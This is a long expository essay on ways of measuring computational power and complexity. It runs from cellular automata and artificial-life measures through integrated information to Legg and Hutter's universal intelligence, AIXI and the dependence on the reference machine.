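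The principle also doesn't account for how hard a system is to program. In his *Book Review on A New Kind of Science* (2002), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson notes that Cook's proof requires encoding the program on the starting row in an extremely complicated way. The simulations known at the time were also exponentially slow. Turlough Neary and Damien Woods removed the exponential slowdown in 2006, but the awkward encoding matters just as much. Aaronson argues that insisting on a tiny program merely replaces an impossible search among programs with an impossible search among input encodings.

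This doesn't refute Wolfram, who can reply that his principle is about sophistication, not convenience. But when people ask whether one system has more computing power than another, they usually want to know how fast it is, how much memory it has and whether they can get it to do anything useful. Systems can differ greatly in all of these while sharing Wolfram's highest level of sophistication.

### The edge of chaos

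Christopher Langton, who helped found the field of artificial life, hoped to infer something about an automaton's computing ability directly from its rule. For automata with two states, his parameter λ (lambda) is the fraction of neighbourhood patterns for which the rule outputs a 1. Rule 110 outputs a 1 for five of its eight patterns, so its λ is 0.625. In Life, a cell and its eight neighbours can form 512 patterns, of which 140 lead to a live cell, so λ is about 0.27.

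If λ is 0, every cell dies at once. Langton sampled automata with increasing values of λ and found that their behaviour went, on average, from orderly to chaotic. Patterns took longer to settle down the closer λ was to the transition. He suggested that automata capable of complex computation would mostly be found near this transition, which people came to call the edge of chaos. The idea is appealing because a computer has to both store information and move it. Frozen patterns can store information but can't move it, while chaotic patterns soon scramble any signal.

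Norman Packard tested the idea in 1988 by evolving automata to decide whether a row contained more 1s than 0s. An automaton had to finish with all 1s if it did and all 0s if it didn't. This is hard for a cellular automaton because each cell updates using only nearby cells, here three on each side, while the answer depends on the whole row. Packard used a genetic algorithm, a program that keeps the best rules in each generation and breeds new ones from them. After 100 generations, his rules had clustered around λ values of 0.23 and 0.83, close to the two places where he had found the transition between order and chaos.

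Mitchell, Crutchfield and Hraber (1993), in *Dynamics, Computation, and the "Edge of Chaos"*, ran a similar experiment. Each run began with 100 rules whose λ values were spread evenly between 0 and 1. In each generation they tried every rule on 300 random rows of 149 cells and scored it by the fraction of cells that ended up correct. They kept the best 50 rules and bred 50 more by splicing pairs together and adding mutations. They did 30 runs of 100 generations each.

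Their rules clustered around 0.43 and 0.57 instead. About 66% of Packard's final rules were in the regions around the two transitions, compared with 5 of their 3,000.

They also explained why good rules for this job should have a λ near 0.5. The job stays the same if we swap all the 1s and 0s. On some rows with a small majority of 1s, a rule that outputs 0 more often than 1 will reduce the number of 1s until they are in the minority, then turn the whole row to 0s, which is the wrong answer. The further λ is from 0.5, the more rows a rule gets wrong in this way. The best rule known at the time, which Péter Gács and two colleagues had designed by hand, has a λ of exactly 0.5. It scored about 0.98, and none of the evolved rules scored above 0.95.

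The evolved rules had λ values slightly off 0.5 because they relied on a crude strategy. Some expanded any large block of 1s to fill the row, and otherwise turned everything to 0s. A λ slightly below 0.5 made such a rule less likely to create a large block of 1s by accident. Other rules did the same with the roles of 0 and 1 reversed.

Mitchell and colleagues didn't know why Packard's result was different, but they guessed that extra randomness in his program, including a higher mutation rate and regular injections of new random rules, had kept it from finding the best rules. They were careful not to claim that they had disproved the edge of chaos hypothesis. If the hypothesis is that any automaton doing a complex computation must be near the transition, the majority job is a counterexample. If it is about automata on average, someone still has to define average behaviour, the edge and computing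 ability. A single job can't test that version, because the best range of λ depends on the job. Life is universal and has a λ near the transition, but one example can't establish a general connection.

λ seems to be at best a rough guide to an automaton's behaviour. It is easy to compute, but automata with the same intermediate λ can behave very differently, and λ does not specify which patterns lead to a 1.

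### Transformation semigroups

Egri-Nagy and Nehaniv wanted a precise measure for finite machines, not necessarily a number. They assign each patch of cells a transformation semigroup, which is a set of states together with a set of functions that take each state to a state. The set of functions is closed, meaning that doing any two of them in a row gives a function in the set. Each function is the overall effect of some sequence of operations, and two sequences give the same function if they have the same effect from every starting state.

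A patch of just two cells is enough to see how this works. Suppose that each cell copies the other at every tick of the clock, and that a user can also set the left cell to 1 or erase it to 0. The patch has four states:

| Starting state | Tick | Tick twice | Set left | Erase left | Set left, then tick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 00 | 00 | 10 | 00 | 01 |
| 01 | 10 | 01 | 11 | 01 | 11 |
| 10 | 01 | 10 | 10 | 00 | 01 |
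| 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 01 | 11 |

Each column after the first is one function. The clock alone gives only two functions, because two ticks restore the starting state. Setting and erasing alone also give two, since only the last operation matters. Combining them gives 14, because the user can, for example, set the left cell, let a tick carry the 1 to the right, and then erase the left cell. Two of the 14 keep the contents of both cells, either in place or swapped. Four each produce a fixed result, whatever the starting state. The other eight keep the contents of one cell, which can end up on either side, and put a fixed 0 or 1 next to it.

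Egri-Nagy and Nehaniv did the same for a 3 by 3 patch of Life. They joined its opposite edges, so that a pattern leaving on the right comes back on the left, and counted the functions for several sets of operations:

| Operations allowed | Number of functions |
|---|---|
| Clock only | 2 |
| Clock, and setting one cell | 11 |
| Clock, and setting or erasing one cell | 35 |
| Clock, and setting or erasing two cells | 551 |
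| Clock, and setting or erasing three cells | 18,984 |
| Setting or erasing three cells, without the clock | 26 |

We can check the first and last of these numbers by hand. On a patch this small, every cell is a neighbour of all eight others, so what happens depends only on how many cells are alive. If three are alive, the whole patch fills up at the next tick and then dies of overcrowding. If four are alive, they stay as they are. Any other number leaves the patch empty. Nothing changes after two ticks, so the clock gives two functions. Without the clock, each of the three cells can end up set, erased or untouched, which makes 3^3 = 27 combinations, or 26 if we exclude the one in which the user does nothing.

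Egri-Nagy and Nehaniv conclude that computing power comes from time evolution and interaction together. They compare it to finding the hundredth prime number. A user can type 541 into a computer or run a program that calculates it, but only the program can find other primes. Setting cells without letting the automaton run is like typing in the answer. Letting it run without interaction is not enough either, because a finite patch left alone settles into a cycle.

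The conclusion is plausible, but the number of functions is not a good argument for it. If a user could set or erase all nine cells and there were no clock, the patch would have 3^9 − 1 = 19,682 functions, which is more than 18,984, but it would only be a notepad with nine boxes. Computing power depends on which functions there are. Setting a cell twice is the same as setting it once, so no combination of setting and erasing can make a cycle, and without cycles the patch can't count.

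Egri-Nagy and Nehaniv hope that a future theory will let us find the largest full transformation semigroup that fits inside a patch of any given size. A full transformation semigroup on n states contains every possible function from those states to themselves, so n would be the number of states a user can control completely. In the two-cell example, n is 2. The user can swap 01 and 10, leave them alone, or send both to either one, but can't make anything cycle through three states. For the notepad, n is only 1, because nothing in it can swap two states. Ranking by n puts the two-cell patch, with 14 functions, above the notepad, with 19,682, which is surely right.

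The method already reaches its limit with a 4 by 4 patch, which has 2^16 = 65,536 states. A function has to list where each state goes, which takes at least 256 kilobytes. The clock alone is manageable, and it produces some interesting behaviour, including a wide glider that repeats every four ticks. But once the user can set even one cell, computing the size of the semigroup isn't feasible. Merging states into groups makes the system smaller, provided that every operation sends all the members of a group to the same group. With the clock and one settable cell, Egri-Nagy and Nehaniv reduced the 65,536 states to 178 this way. However, two of the 178 stand for more than 65,000 of the original states, so most of the detail is lost.

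A kilobyte of computer memory has 2^8,192 states, and nobody could list the states of a flatworm. The measure also depends on the interface. The same patch of Life gives 11 functions or 18,984, depending on which cells the user can reach. This is sensible if we want to know what someone can do with a machine, but a comparison between a worm and a chip would depend partly on what the experimenter could do to each.

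Semigroups also don't form a single order. A device that cycles through three states can't do what one that cycles through four does, or vice versa. Ranking them requires choosing a number to extract from each, such as n, and discarding the rest of the information.

### Which automata can emulate which

We can also compare two automata by checking whether one can emulate the other. *Computational Hierarchy of Elementary Cellular Automata* (Hudcová and Mikolov, 2021) tries this with all 256 elementary rules. Rule A emulates rule B if we can replace each 0 and each 1 in B's row with a fixed block of k cells, run A for k steps, and always get the blocks for B's next row. For example, rule 148 can emulate rule 184 with blocks of two cells. Rule 184 solves a relaxed version of the majority problem, so rule 148 can solve it too if the input is encoded first.

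Comparing cellular automata by which others they can emulate avoids having to choose a separate task to test them on. A rule that can emulate a universal rule must itself be universal.

Rules 41 and 97 rank highest, as each can emulate nine others. Four very disordered rules, including rules 30 and 45, rank lowest because they can't emulate anything except trivially, using blocks of one cell. Rule 30 looks so random that the software package Mathematica has used it to generate random numbers. Under Wolfram's principle, we would expect rule 30 to be as sophisticated as rule 110, but it is at the bottom of the emulation ranking.

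The two views don't strictly contradict each other, because Hudcová and Mikolov could only check blocks of up to 11 cells, and the work roughly quadruples with each extra cell. Rule 30 might still emulate another rule with blocks of a million cells. Rule 110 isn't among the 15 rules that emulate six or more others, even though it is universal and could in principle simulate all of them. The ranking measures what a rule can emulate with small blocks, which is useful because universality ignores block size. But the score counts other rules from the same list of 256, so it has no obvious meaning for a worm or a laptop.

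### Where the computing happens

In *A framework for the local information dynamics of distributed computation*, Lizier, Prokopenko and Zomaya (2008) measured three quantities, in bits, at every cell and time step of running automata. Storage is how much a cell's own past helps to predict its next state. Transfer is how much a neighbour adds to the prediction once that past is known. Modification happens where stored and transferred information combine into something new. For example, a cell that alternates between 0 and 1 stores one bit because its past fully predicts its next state, while a cell that behaves like a series of coin tosses stores nothing because its past doesn't help with the prediction.

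These measurements gave the first quantitative evidence that, as people had long suspected, an automaton stores information in stationary repeating patterns, transmits it through gliders, and processes it when gliders collide.

One of the automata solves the majority problem more than 70% of the time. Regions of all 1s or all 0s form first, and store which state is more common locally. Where they meet, a checkerboard pattern may spread at one cell per step, marking that part of the row as undecided. When the checkerboard runs into a sharp boundary between 1s and 0s, the region on the far side of the boundary takes over, advancing at three cells per step. We can therefore follow how the automaton reaches its answer, which we couldn't do from a single overall score.

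Lizier and colleagues say they don't try to measure an automaton's computation as a whole. Adding up the bits would be a mistake anyway, because a row of cells that alternate forever stores one bit in every cell but computes nothing of interest.

### Capacity and adaptation

Information processing capacity, which Joni Dambre and colleagues introduced in 2012, gives a system a total score. An experimenter feeds random inputs into the system and tries to reconstruct a function of the recent inputs, such as the product of the last two, using a weighted sum of the system's variables. A perfect reconstruction scores 1 and a useless one scores 0. The capacity is the sum of the scores over a large set of functions that don't overlap. Experimenters can measure it in a circuit, a simulation or a dish of neurons, as long as they can feed in inputs and read out variables.

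The total can't be greater than the number of variables that the experimenter reads, and it equals that number if the variables are independent and the system gradually forgets old inputs. A system that meets these conditions and has 100 variables scores 100, however well or badly it is designed. The breakdown of the total is more informative, since one system may use its capacity to remember inputs for a long time and another to combine them in complicated ways.

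Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that capacity doesn't describe how a system transforms information. They propose three classes of their own. A Class I system, such as a simple thermostat, reacts to its input and has no memory. A Class II system has a memory but always follows the same rule. Their example is the memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the current that has already passed through it. In a Class III system, the rule changes because of what the system has done. They argue that a system must be in Class III to be an agent, but that this isn't enough to make it one.

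The test was tried on simulated devices by plotting output against input. The thermostat's points fell on two straight lines. The memristor's plot traced the same loop repeatedly, a sign of memory. For a memristor that adjusted its own sensitivity, the loop slowly drifted, a sign that the rule was changing. Since the test needs only inputs and outputs, experimenters could try it on neurons as well as circuits.

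But the line between a changing memory and a changing rule depends on how we describe the system. The adjustable memristor follows fixed equations too, and if we count its sensitivity as part of its memory, it moves down to Class II. Similarly, someone could build a computer in Life and run a program on it that learns from its mistakes. Kagan and colleagues would presumably put the program in Class III, even though the cells underneath it always follow the same rule.

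## Complexity and its growth in artificial life

A cellular automaton's rule never changes, but the patterns on its grid can become more elaborate as it runs. Artificial life researchers want to achieve open-ended evolution, in which this growth continues indefinitely and new kinds of things keep appearing in a simulated world, as they have on Earth. Most artificial worlds so far have produced some novelty and then plateaued, according to *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025). A measure that rose only while new things kept appearing would show when a world had stalled, and a program could use it to search for worlds that keep producing novelty.

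The two best-known measures of information don't work for tracking the growth of complexity in artificial life. Shannon entropy is the average surprise of a source's output, where an outcome with probability p carries −log2 p bits of surprise. A fair coin gives one bit per toss, the most that a source with two outcomes can give, and a source that always produces the same outcome gives none. Kolmogorov complexity is also highest for random sequences, such as coin tosses. By either measure, a simulated world that decayed into random noise would appear to be growing more complex.

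An organism contains more information than a crystal but less than random noise. As Bennett explains in *Complexity in the Universe*, a genome has to work, so it contains less information than a random string of the same length. Some of that information records accidents of evolution that could have gone differently. A useful measure of complexity should give a high score to an organism and low scores to both a crystal and noise.

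### Logical depth

Charles Bennett, a researcher at IBM, proposed measuring complexity in computing time instead of bits. He defined an object's logical depth as roughly the number of steps a computer needs to produce it from a description close to the shortest possible. A crystal is shallow because a short loop prints it quickly. Noise is shallow too, because its shortest program, though long, only prints data it already contains. An organism should be deep, because the only plausible way to produce one is a very long evolution.

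Bennett repeats the exact definition in *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself* (2012). An object is d-deep with s bits of significance if any program that prints it in under d steps could be compressed by s bits or more. For example, a program could print the second million digits of pi quickly by containing all of them, which takes about 3.3 million bits. But a short, slow program can calculate pi and discard the first million digits, so almost all of those bits are unnecessary. The digits are deep if no short program can print them quickly, but nobody has proved that none can.

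Depth matches intuition well in some awkward cases. Adding a single bacterium to a flask of sterile broth greatly increases the depth of the contents, but its billions of descendants add very little. An old rock isn't deep if a computer could quickly simulate its uneventful history. Bennett also proved that a fast deterministic process can't turn a shallow object into a deep one, and that a fast random process can do so only with low probability.

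Nobody can use depth to monitor a simulation, because proving that an object is deep takes exponential effort and proving that it is shallow is impossible in general. A proof of shallowness would have to show that some fast program can't be compressed.

Depth also has little to do with ability. A flatworm that died a minute ago is about as deep as a live one. Bennett intended this, because he wanted a measure that would count books, fossils and dead bodies as complex even though they don't do anything.

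### Statistical complexity

James Crutchfield and Karl Young defined a measure that is easier to calculate. In *Between order and chaos*, Crutchfield (2011) starts with a process that produces a series of observations. He groups pasts that lead to exactly the same predictions about the future, and calls each group a causal state. The statistical complexity is the entropy of these states, −Σ Pr(σ) log2 Pr(σ), where Pr(σ) is the fraction of the time the process spends in state σ. It is the amount of information about the past that the best possible predictor has to keep.

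For a fair coin, every past gives the same prediction, so there is one causal state and the complexity is zero. A crystal made of one repeating atom also scores zero. If two kinds of atom alternate, we need to know which came last to predict the next, and the score is one bit. A process that tosses a coin to choose each symbol, except after a 1, when it always produces a 0, scores about 0.92 bits, because it spends two-thirds of its time in the coin-tossing state and one-third in the state where it must produce a 0.

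Statistical complexity is much harder to measure in an organism than in a cellular automaton. *A Unified Paradigm of Organized Complexity and Semantic Information Theory* (2016) points out that the measure applies only to probability distributions, so we would need many observations of flatworms, for example, and the result would depend on what we chose to record. Experiments described in *Methods and Techniques of Complex Systems Science* found that statistical complexity rises as a cellular automaton organises itself.

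Even a correct value for statistical complexity doesn't measure how well a process performs any task. A digital clock that shows hours and minutes has 1,440 equally common states, so its statistical complexity is about 10.5 bits. The clock has no goal, and adding a display for seconds would raise its complexity.

### Physical complexity in Avida

In *Evolution of Biological Complexity*, Adami, Ofria and Collier (2000) defined a genome's physical complexity as the information it contains about its environment, which came closer to measuring something useful to the organism. They measured it in Avida, a simulation in which small programs copy themselves with occasional errors. The programs compete for space on a 60 by 60 grid, so those that reproduce faster tend to take over.

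In their main experiment, each genome had 100 instructions chosen from 28 kinds. To find out how much each position mattered, they replaced its instruction with every alternative and checked whether the program could still reproduce about as well. If N instructions work at a position, its entropy is the logarithm of N to base 28. A position where anything works has an entropy of 1, and one where only a single instruction works has an entropy of 0. The complexity is the genome's length minus the sum of these entropies:

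C = ℓ − Σ H(i)

A position where five instructions work has an entropy of about 0.48, for example, so it adds 0.52 to the total.

Random code scores zero because any of its instructions could be replaced without loss. Without the test of survival, we would only count variation between copies, and a crystal would get the maximum score because every copy of its repeating unit is the same.

Adami and colleagues compared two genomes from the same experiment, 203 generations apart, on either side of a major innovation. Complexity had increased by about six instructions' worth of information. It rose steadily over the whole experiment, though the estimate briefly overshot after each innovation. When a successful genome takes over, its useless instructions become common along with its useful ones, and for a while they all look essential.

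Adami and colleagues argue that physical complexity must rise in a large asexual population whose environment stays fixed, because selection removes any mutation that destroys useful information. Changing the environment generally reduces physical complexity, according to *Physical Complexity of Symbolic Sequences*. The bacterium *Mycoplasma mycoides* has a complexity of nearly a million base pairs inside an animal's airways but almost zero in most other places, where it can't survive.

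This is the best of the three measures if we care about what organisms can do, since the information it counts helps them reproduce. But it measures how much of the genome is needed rather than how well the organism performs, so a mutation that made a program copy itself twice as fast could leave the number of essential instructions unchanged. *Some Techniques for the Measurement of Complexity in Tierra* also objects that Avida's programs don't interact directly and that researchers have to set them tasks, such as logical operations, to keep evolution from stagnating.

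### Evolutionary activity

In 1992, Mark Bedau and Norman Packard introduced a method that tracks which innovations last rather than how complex each organism is. A researcher chooses the components to follow, such as genotypes or families of species, and gives each one a counter that goes up by one for every time step it exists. If a world contains three genotypes that are 10, 4 and 1 steps old, its diversity is 3, its total activity is 15 and its mean activity is 5. A separate statistic, new activity, covers components that have only just lasted long enough to suggest they are useful.

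Some components last by luck, so researchers compare each simulation with a second run called a neutral shadow. Births and deaths in the shadow happen at the same times as in the original, and mutations are equally common, but the program picks at random which organisms reproduce and which die. Activity above the shadow's level is evidence of adaptation.

Bedau, Snyder and colleagues (1997), in *A Comparison of Evolutionary Activity in Artificial Evolving Systems*, measured evolutionary activity in two simulations and in the fossil record. In one simulation, Bugs, agents look for food on blocks of nine squares and evolve routes that visit more of them. After at least three big improvements, the population drifted among strategies that worked equally well. In the other, Evita, programs evolved to copy themselves faster, and most of the improvement came at the very beginning. Neither simulation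 had a long-term upward trend. In the fossil record of 7,111 families, however, total activity and diversity both grew faster than linearly from the start of the Cambrian period.

*A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics* (Bedau, Snyder and Packard, 1998) then sorted evolving systems into three classes. The systems included Echo, a richer simulation by John Holland in which agents fight, trade and mate.

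| Class of adaptive activity | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. None | Bounded | Zero | Zero | Shadow runs; Echo with extreme mutation rates |
| 2. Bounded | Bounded | Positive | Bounded | Echo with moderate mutation and frequent interaction |
| 3. Unbounded | Unbounded | Positive | Bounded | Fossil families |

The comparison isn't quite fair, because nobody can run a shadow of the Earth. Bedau and colleagues instead assumed that any family that lasted long enough to leave fossils must have been well adapted. Recent fossils are also easier to find than old ones, which exaggerates the growth in diversity. The early part of the Bugs run looks rather like the fossil record, so perhaps life on Earth hasn't reached its plateau yet. Bedau and colleagues thought a better explanation was that organisms keep creating new niches for other organisms, which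 their simulations didn't allow.

Alastair Channon later built Geb, a simulation that passed the test. *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents* describes Geb as a grid of 400 squares on which agents with evolving neural networks fight and reproduce. Channon doubted the test as soon as Geb had passed it, revised how it used the shadow run, and found that Geb passed again. Two other researchers, Stout and Spector, tried to pass the revised test with deliberately unlifelike systems and failed. Geb has room for only 400 agents, each with at most 20 neurons, so its diversity must have a limit, and "unbounded" can only describe a trend over the length of a run.

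Even a genuine class 3 result wouldn't show that organisms were becoming more capable. Since the end of the Permian period, total activity in the fossil record has risen mainly because there are more families. A hundred new families of snails would increase it even if none of them found food better than the old ones. Bedau and colleagues say they measure adaptation, not complexity, and the two can differ a lot. *Some Techniques for the Measurement of Complexity in Tierra* reports that, over the same 550 million years, complexity has hardly grown by several measures since an initial jump in the Cambrian.

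Stephen Jay Gould argued that any apparent trend towards complexity could be a drunkard's walk. Life started out about as simple as it could be, so random changes could only spread it towards greater complexity. On this view, the complexity of the most complex organism would rise over time even if selection never favoured complexity.

### Searching for interesting worlds

Depth is impossible to monitor, and evolutionary activity requires choosing components in advance. In *Evolving Structures in Complex Systems*, Cisneros, Sivic and Mikolov (2019) wanted a measure that a computer could calculate from the grid alone. They first compressed the final state of each elementary cellular automaton. The compressed sizes roughly reproduced Wolfram's classes, but the most disordered rules had the largest files, and a medium-sized file could mean either interesting structure or slowly spreading disorder.

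One way to measure complexity in a cellular automaton is to train a small neural network to predict each cell from its neighbours at one time step, then test it on a later state of the same automaton. The score is the network's error at the first time step divided by its error at the later one. If disorder has spread in between, the later error is larger and the score falls. If the grid is complicated but the same kinds of structure persist, the score stays high.

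They tried this on 500 random rules with three states per cell, 46 of which they had labelled interesting because they could see non-trivial structures. The ten top-scoring rules were all interesting, and the top 100 included 41 of the 46. A classifier that used the score was right 95.3% of the time, a modest improvement on the 91.3% from using compressed size alone and the roughly 90% from calling every rule uninteresting. In a separate search, the Game of Life scored in the top 1%.

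This makes the score a good filter for finding automata with gliders and other lasting structures, but it doesn't really measure growth. A grid that has stopped changing has the same error at both times and scores exactly 1, and Cisneros and colleagues left out runs that ended this way when they ranked the Game of Life. They hope that worlds with open-ended evolution could lead to general AI. They may be right, since a world that stays simple probably won't produce anything intelligent, but a world can be full of gliders without producing intelligence.

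*Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) replaces the small network with CLIP, a much larger one trained on images and captions. It uses CLIP to compare each frame of a simulation with all the earlier frames, and the less a frame resembles them, the higher the score for open-endedness. Noise probably wouldn't score well, because one screen of static looks much like another. But the score measures whether the picture looks new, and according to the paper, its method for getting the most novelty may not suit people who want each stage of evolution to build on the last.

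Other researchers have kept the evolutionary activity measure but changed what it counts. *Flow-Lenia* (2025) studies a continuous cellular automaton in which creatures are made of a fixed amount of matter. One counter adds up the matter belonging to each type of creature, so a dominant type can score well even if it never changes. A second counter goes up only when a type's share of the population is growing, so a long period of stasis does not count as progress.

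With either change, researchers must still decide beforehand what to count. *TerraLingua* (2026), which studies a simulated world of language-model agents, argues that this is a problem for most definitions of open-endedness, because the novelty may appear in something nobody thought to track. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) notes that researchers still don't agree on what open-ended evolution is, and that some existing metrics make sense only in Avida.

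### Integrated information

Integrated information (Φ) comes from Giulio Tononi's theory of consciousness and is meant to measure how much a system affects itself as a whole, regardless of what an observer sees it doing. To calculate it, researchers work out how much the current state of each element, and of each combination of elements, constrains the system's previous and next states. They then cut the system in two by replacing the signals that cross the cut in one direction with noise. Φ is the amount of this constraint lost under the least damaging cut.

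In *The Intrinsic Cause-Effect Power of Discrete Dynamical Systems*, Albantakis and Tononi (2015) calculated integrated information (Φ) for elementary cellular automata with only a few cells. Under rule 204, each cell keeps its own state forever, so cutting the connections between cells changes nothing and Φ is zero. A row of independent coin tosses would also have a Φ of zero, because the tosses don't affect each other. With five cells, the chaotic class 3 rules had the highest values, and class 4 rules had intermediate to high ones. Rules with a higher Φ also tended to take longer to settle down in larger grids. But the calculation becomes unmanageable beyond a small number of elements, so nobody can calculate Φ for even a simple animal such as a flatworm.

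Albantakis and Tononi also studied simulated animals called animats, each with two sensors, two motors and up to four elements in between. Blocks of different sizes fell towards an animat, which had to catch some and avoid others. The task had four versions, and the harder ones required more memory. For each version, Albantakis and Tononi ran evolution 50 times for 60,000 generations.

On the hardest version of the task, only animats with a Φ above zero did well, probably because an integrated network can perform more functions with the same few elements. On the easiest version, 13 of the 50 runs produced animats that never made a mistake, and in seven of those runs the animats had a Φ of zero.

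Even on the hardest version of the task, Φ was a poor guide to which animats were best. It correlated with success across all generations, but many of those animats were ancestors or descendants of one another. Among the final animats from the 50 separate runs, the correlation was no longer statistically significant. Albantakis and Tononi explain that animats were not penalized for extra integration, so an animat could have a high Φ and still be bad at the task. They had to measure performance by counting the blocks each animat caught and avoided correctly.

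## Intelligence as success across environments

The number of blocks an animat catches measures its success in one environment. Universal intelligence, a score that Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007, measures success across every environment that a computer could simulate.

### From a definition to a formula

Legg and Hutter compared many experts' definitions of intelligence and condensed them into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". To turn this into a formula, they had to decide what counts as achieving a goal, which environments to include and how to combine the results.

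Rewards represent goals here, as in the coin game, and each reward is between 0 and 1. An environment can reward winning at chess or finding food, so the single aim of collecting reward covers very different tasks.

When agents are compared by total reward, their ranking can depend on how many rounds are counted. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round, while another explores for 80 rounds, earning 0.2 on average, and then earns 1.0 in every round. After 100 rounds the first agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 rounds the second leads by 936 to 900. A common solution is to discount later rewards, say by 5% per round, but then a reward 100 rounds away counts for almost nothing, and the agent has little reason to plan more than about 20 rounds ahead. To avoid making the score depend on a discount rate, Legg and Hutter include only environments whose total reward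 can never exceed 1, however long the agent keeps going. An agent's result in an environment is its expected total reward, a number between 0 and 1.

Legg and Hutter include every such environment whose probabilities a computer can calculate. There are infinitely many, so they can't all have the same weight. Simpler environments get more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. IQ tests also rely on this principle. If a question asks what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, but it gives 58 for k = 5, which a tester would mark wrong.

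The weight of an environment is 2 to the power of minus its Kolmogorov complexity, so every extra bit in its shortest program halves its weight. The universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all the environments μ, K(μ) is the complexity of an environment and V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in it. The weights add up to less than 1, so no agent can score more than 1.

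The formula gives sensible rankings in simple cases. An agent that acts at random scores low. An agent that keeps a table of which action has earned the most reward after each observation should beat it, because almost any environment has some regularity to exploit. In an environment that rewards an agent only for doing the opposite of what it did last time, an agent that also remembers its recent actions does better than the table-keeper. Another environment is a playground slide, where climbing the ladder earns nothing but sliding down earns 16 times as much reward as resting at the bottom. An agent that looks two steps ahead will climb. Deep Blue, IBM's chess-only computer, would score below even the table-keeper, because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many.

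The weights are the most debatable part of the formula. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the basis for the formula. The formula can't be used as evidence that preferring simple explanations is intelligent, because the weights already assume that it is.

### AIXI, the agent with the top score

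The score grew out of Hutter's earlier definition of an ideal agent called AIXI. AIXI starts by treating every computable environment as a possible description of the world, weighted as in the formula. As observations come in, it shifts weight towards the environments that predicted them well. Before each action, it considers every possible future and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

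The score is the expected reward under those weights, which AIXI maximises, so no agent can score higher. Whether an upper bound rules out explosive growth depends on how we choose the scale. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still uses the score as a continuum, with human-level AI and superintelligence along it and AIXI at the top.

Nobody can build AIXI, because it would have to know the Kolmogorov complexity of every environment. Even with that knowledge, it could not feasibly work through all the possible futures.

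### Changing the reference machine

Changing the reference machine changes the complexity of each environment, and therefore its weight. For example, a machine that resembles the programming language Lisp has short programs for environments built from lists, while one that resembles Prolog has short programs for environments with logical rules (Legg and Veness, 2011, *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*).

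Suppose there are only two environments, one based on lists and one on logical rules. Agent A earns 0.9 in the list environment and 0.2 in the logical one. Agent B earns 0.5 and 1.0. On the Lisp-like machine the complexities are 3 and 5 bits, so the weights are 1/8 and 1/32. A scores 0.9/8 + 0.2/32, or about 0.119, and B scores 0.5/8 + 1.0/32, or about 0.094. On the Prolog-like machine the complexities are the other way round:

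| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward in the list environment | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Reward in the logical environment | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Score with complexities 3 and 5 | 0.119 | 0.094 |
| Score with complexities 5 and 3 | 0.053 | 0.141 |

A is the more intelligent agent on the first machine and B is on the second, even though the agents and environments are the same.

Theorists who study Kolmogorov complexity usually avoid this problem by proving only theorems that hold for every universal machine, as *Realism about the external world* (2026) explains. But if two machines can differ by up to a fixed number of bits, the weights they give can differ by up to a fixed factor. Two bits make a factor of 4, which was enough to reverse the ranking of A and B. A hundred bits make a factor of about 10^30, which puts no useful limit on how much a score between 0 and 1 can change.

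### Bad universal priors

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how bad this can get. It studies universal mixtures, which are weighted blends of all computable environments, with every weight above zero. Every reference machine gives such a mixture. A policy is a rule that determines an agent's next action after any history of actions, observations and rewards.

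Their main theorem applies to any computable policy π, any universal mixture ξ and any ε > 0. For each such choice, there is a universal mixture ξ′ under which the action π prescribes is the only optimal action whenever the history so far is consistent with π and the expected future reward of following π under ξ is greater than ε.

In the proof, Leike and Hutter construct an environment that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π, but gives zero reward forever once it deviates. They give this environment 1/ε times as much weight as ξ, or 100 times as much if ε is 0.01. An agent that follows π never sees evidence against being in this environment, because it behaves the same as ξ until the agent deviates. Deviating gives no reward in this environment and at most 1 in ξ, so its expected reward is at most 1/101. Following π has an expected reward of more than 1/100. An AIXI that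 starts with these weights will therefore follow π and never find out that it isn't in the environment that punishes deviation.

Leike and Hutter prove that for any computable policy π, even one that does nothing, some universal mixture gives it a score as close as we like to the maximum. They also prove that an AIXI built for one mixture can score as close as we like to the minimum on another. We can make a particular AIXI score badly by giving nearly all the weight to an environment in which its first action leads to zero reward forever and every other first action leads to full reward forever.

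Any ranking of agents over all computable environments has to come from the weights given to those environments. Without weights, one agent could be called more intelligent than another only if it did at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. No agent can meet this standard, because wherever two agents first act differently, there is a computable environment that rewards the first agent's choice forever and never rewards the second's, and another that does the reverse.

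### Natural machines and restricted environments

One could object to using such a strange reference machine, but it is hard to say what makes a machine natural. Legg and Hutter suggest choosing one with few states and symbols, and expect that switching between simple machines would make little difference to the scores of highly intelligent agents. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural. Markus Müller tried to define natural machines in 2010 using a random walk among universal machines, in which a step to another machine is more likely if a short program can simulate it. The natural machines would have been those the walk visited most once it settled into a stable pattern, but he found that no such pattern exists.

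We could also require a short translator between the chosen machine and an ordinary one, but we would then have to choose the ordinary machine, and the requirement might not exclude much. With ε at 0.01, the machine with the threat needs only 7 extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs. The translator in the other direction has to include a description of the policy, which is short if the policy is to do nothing.

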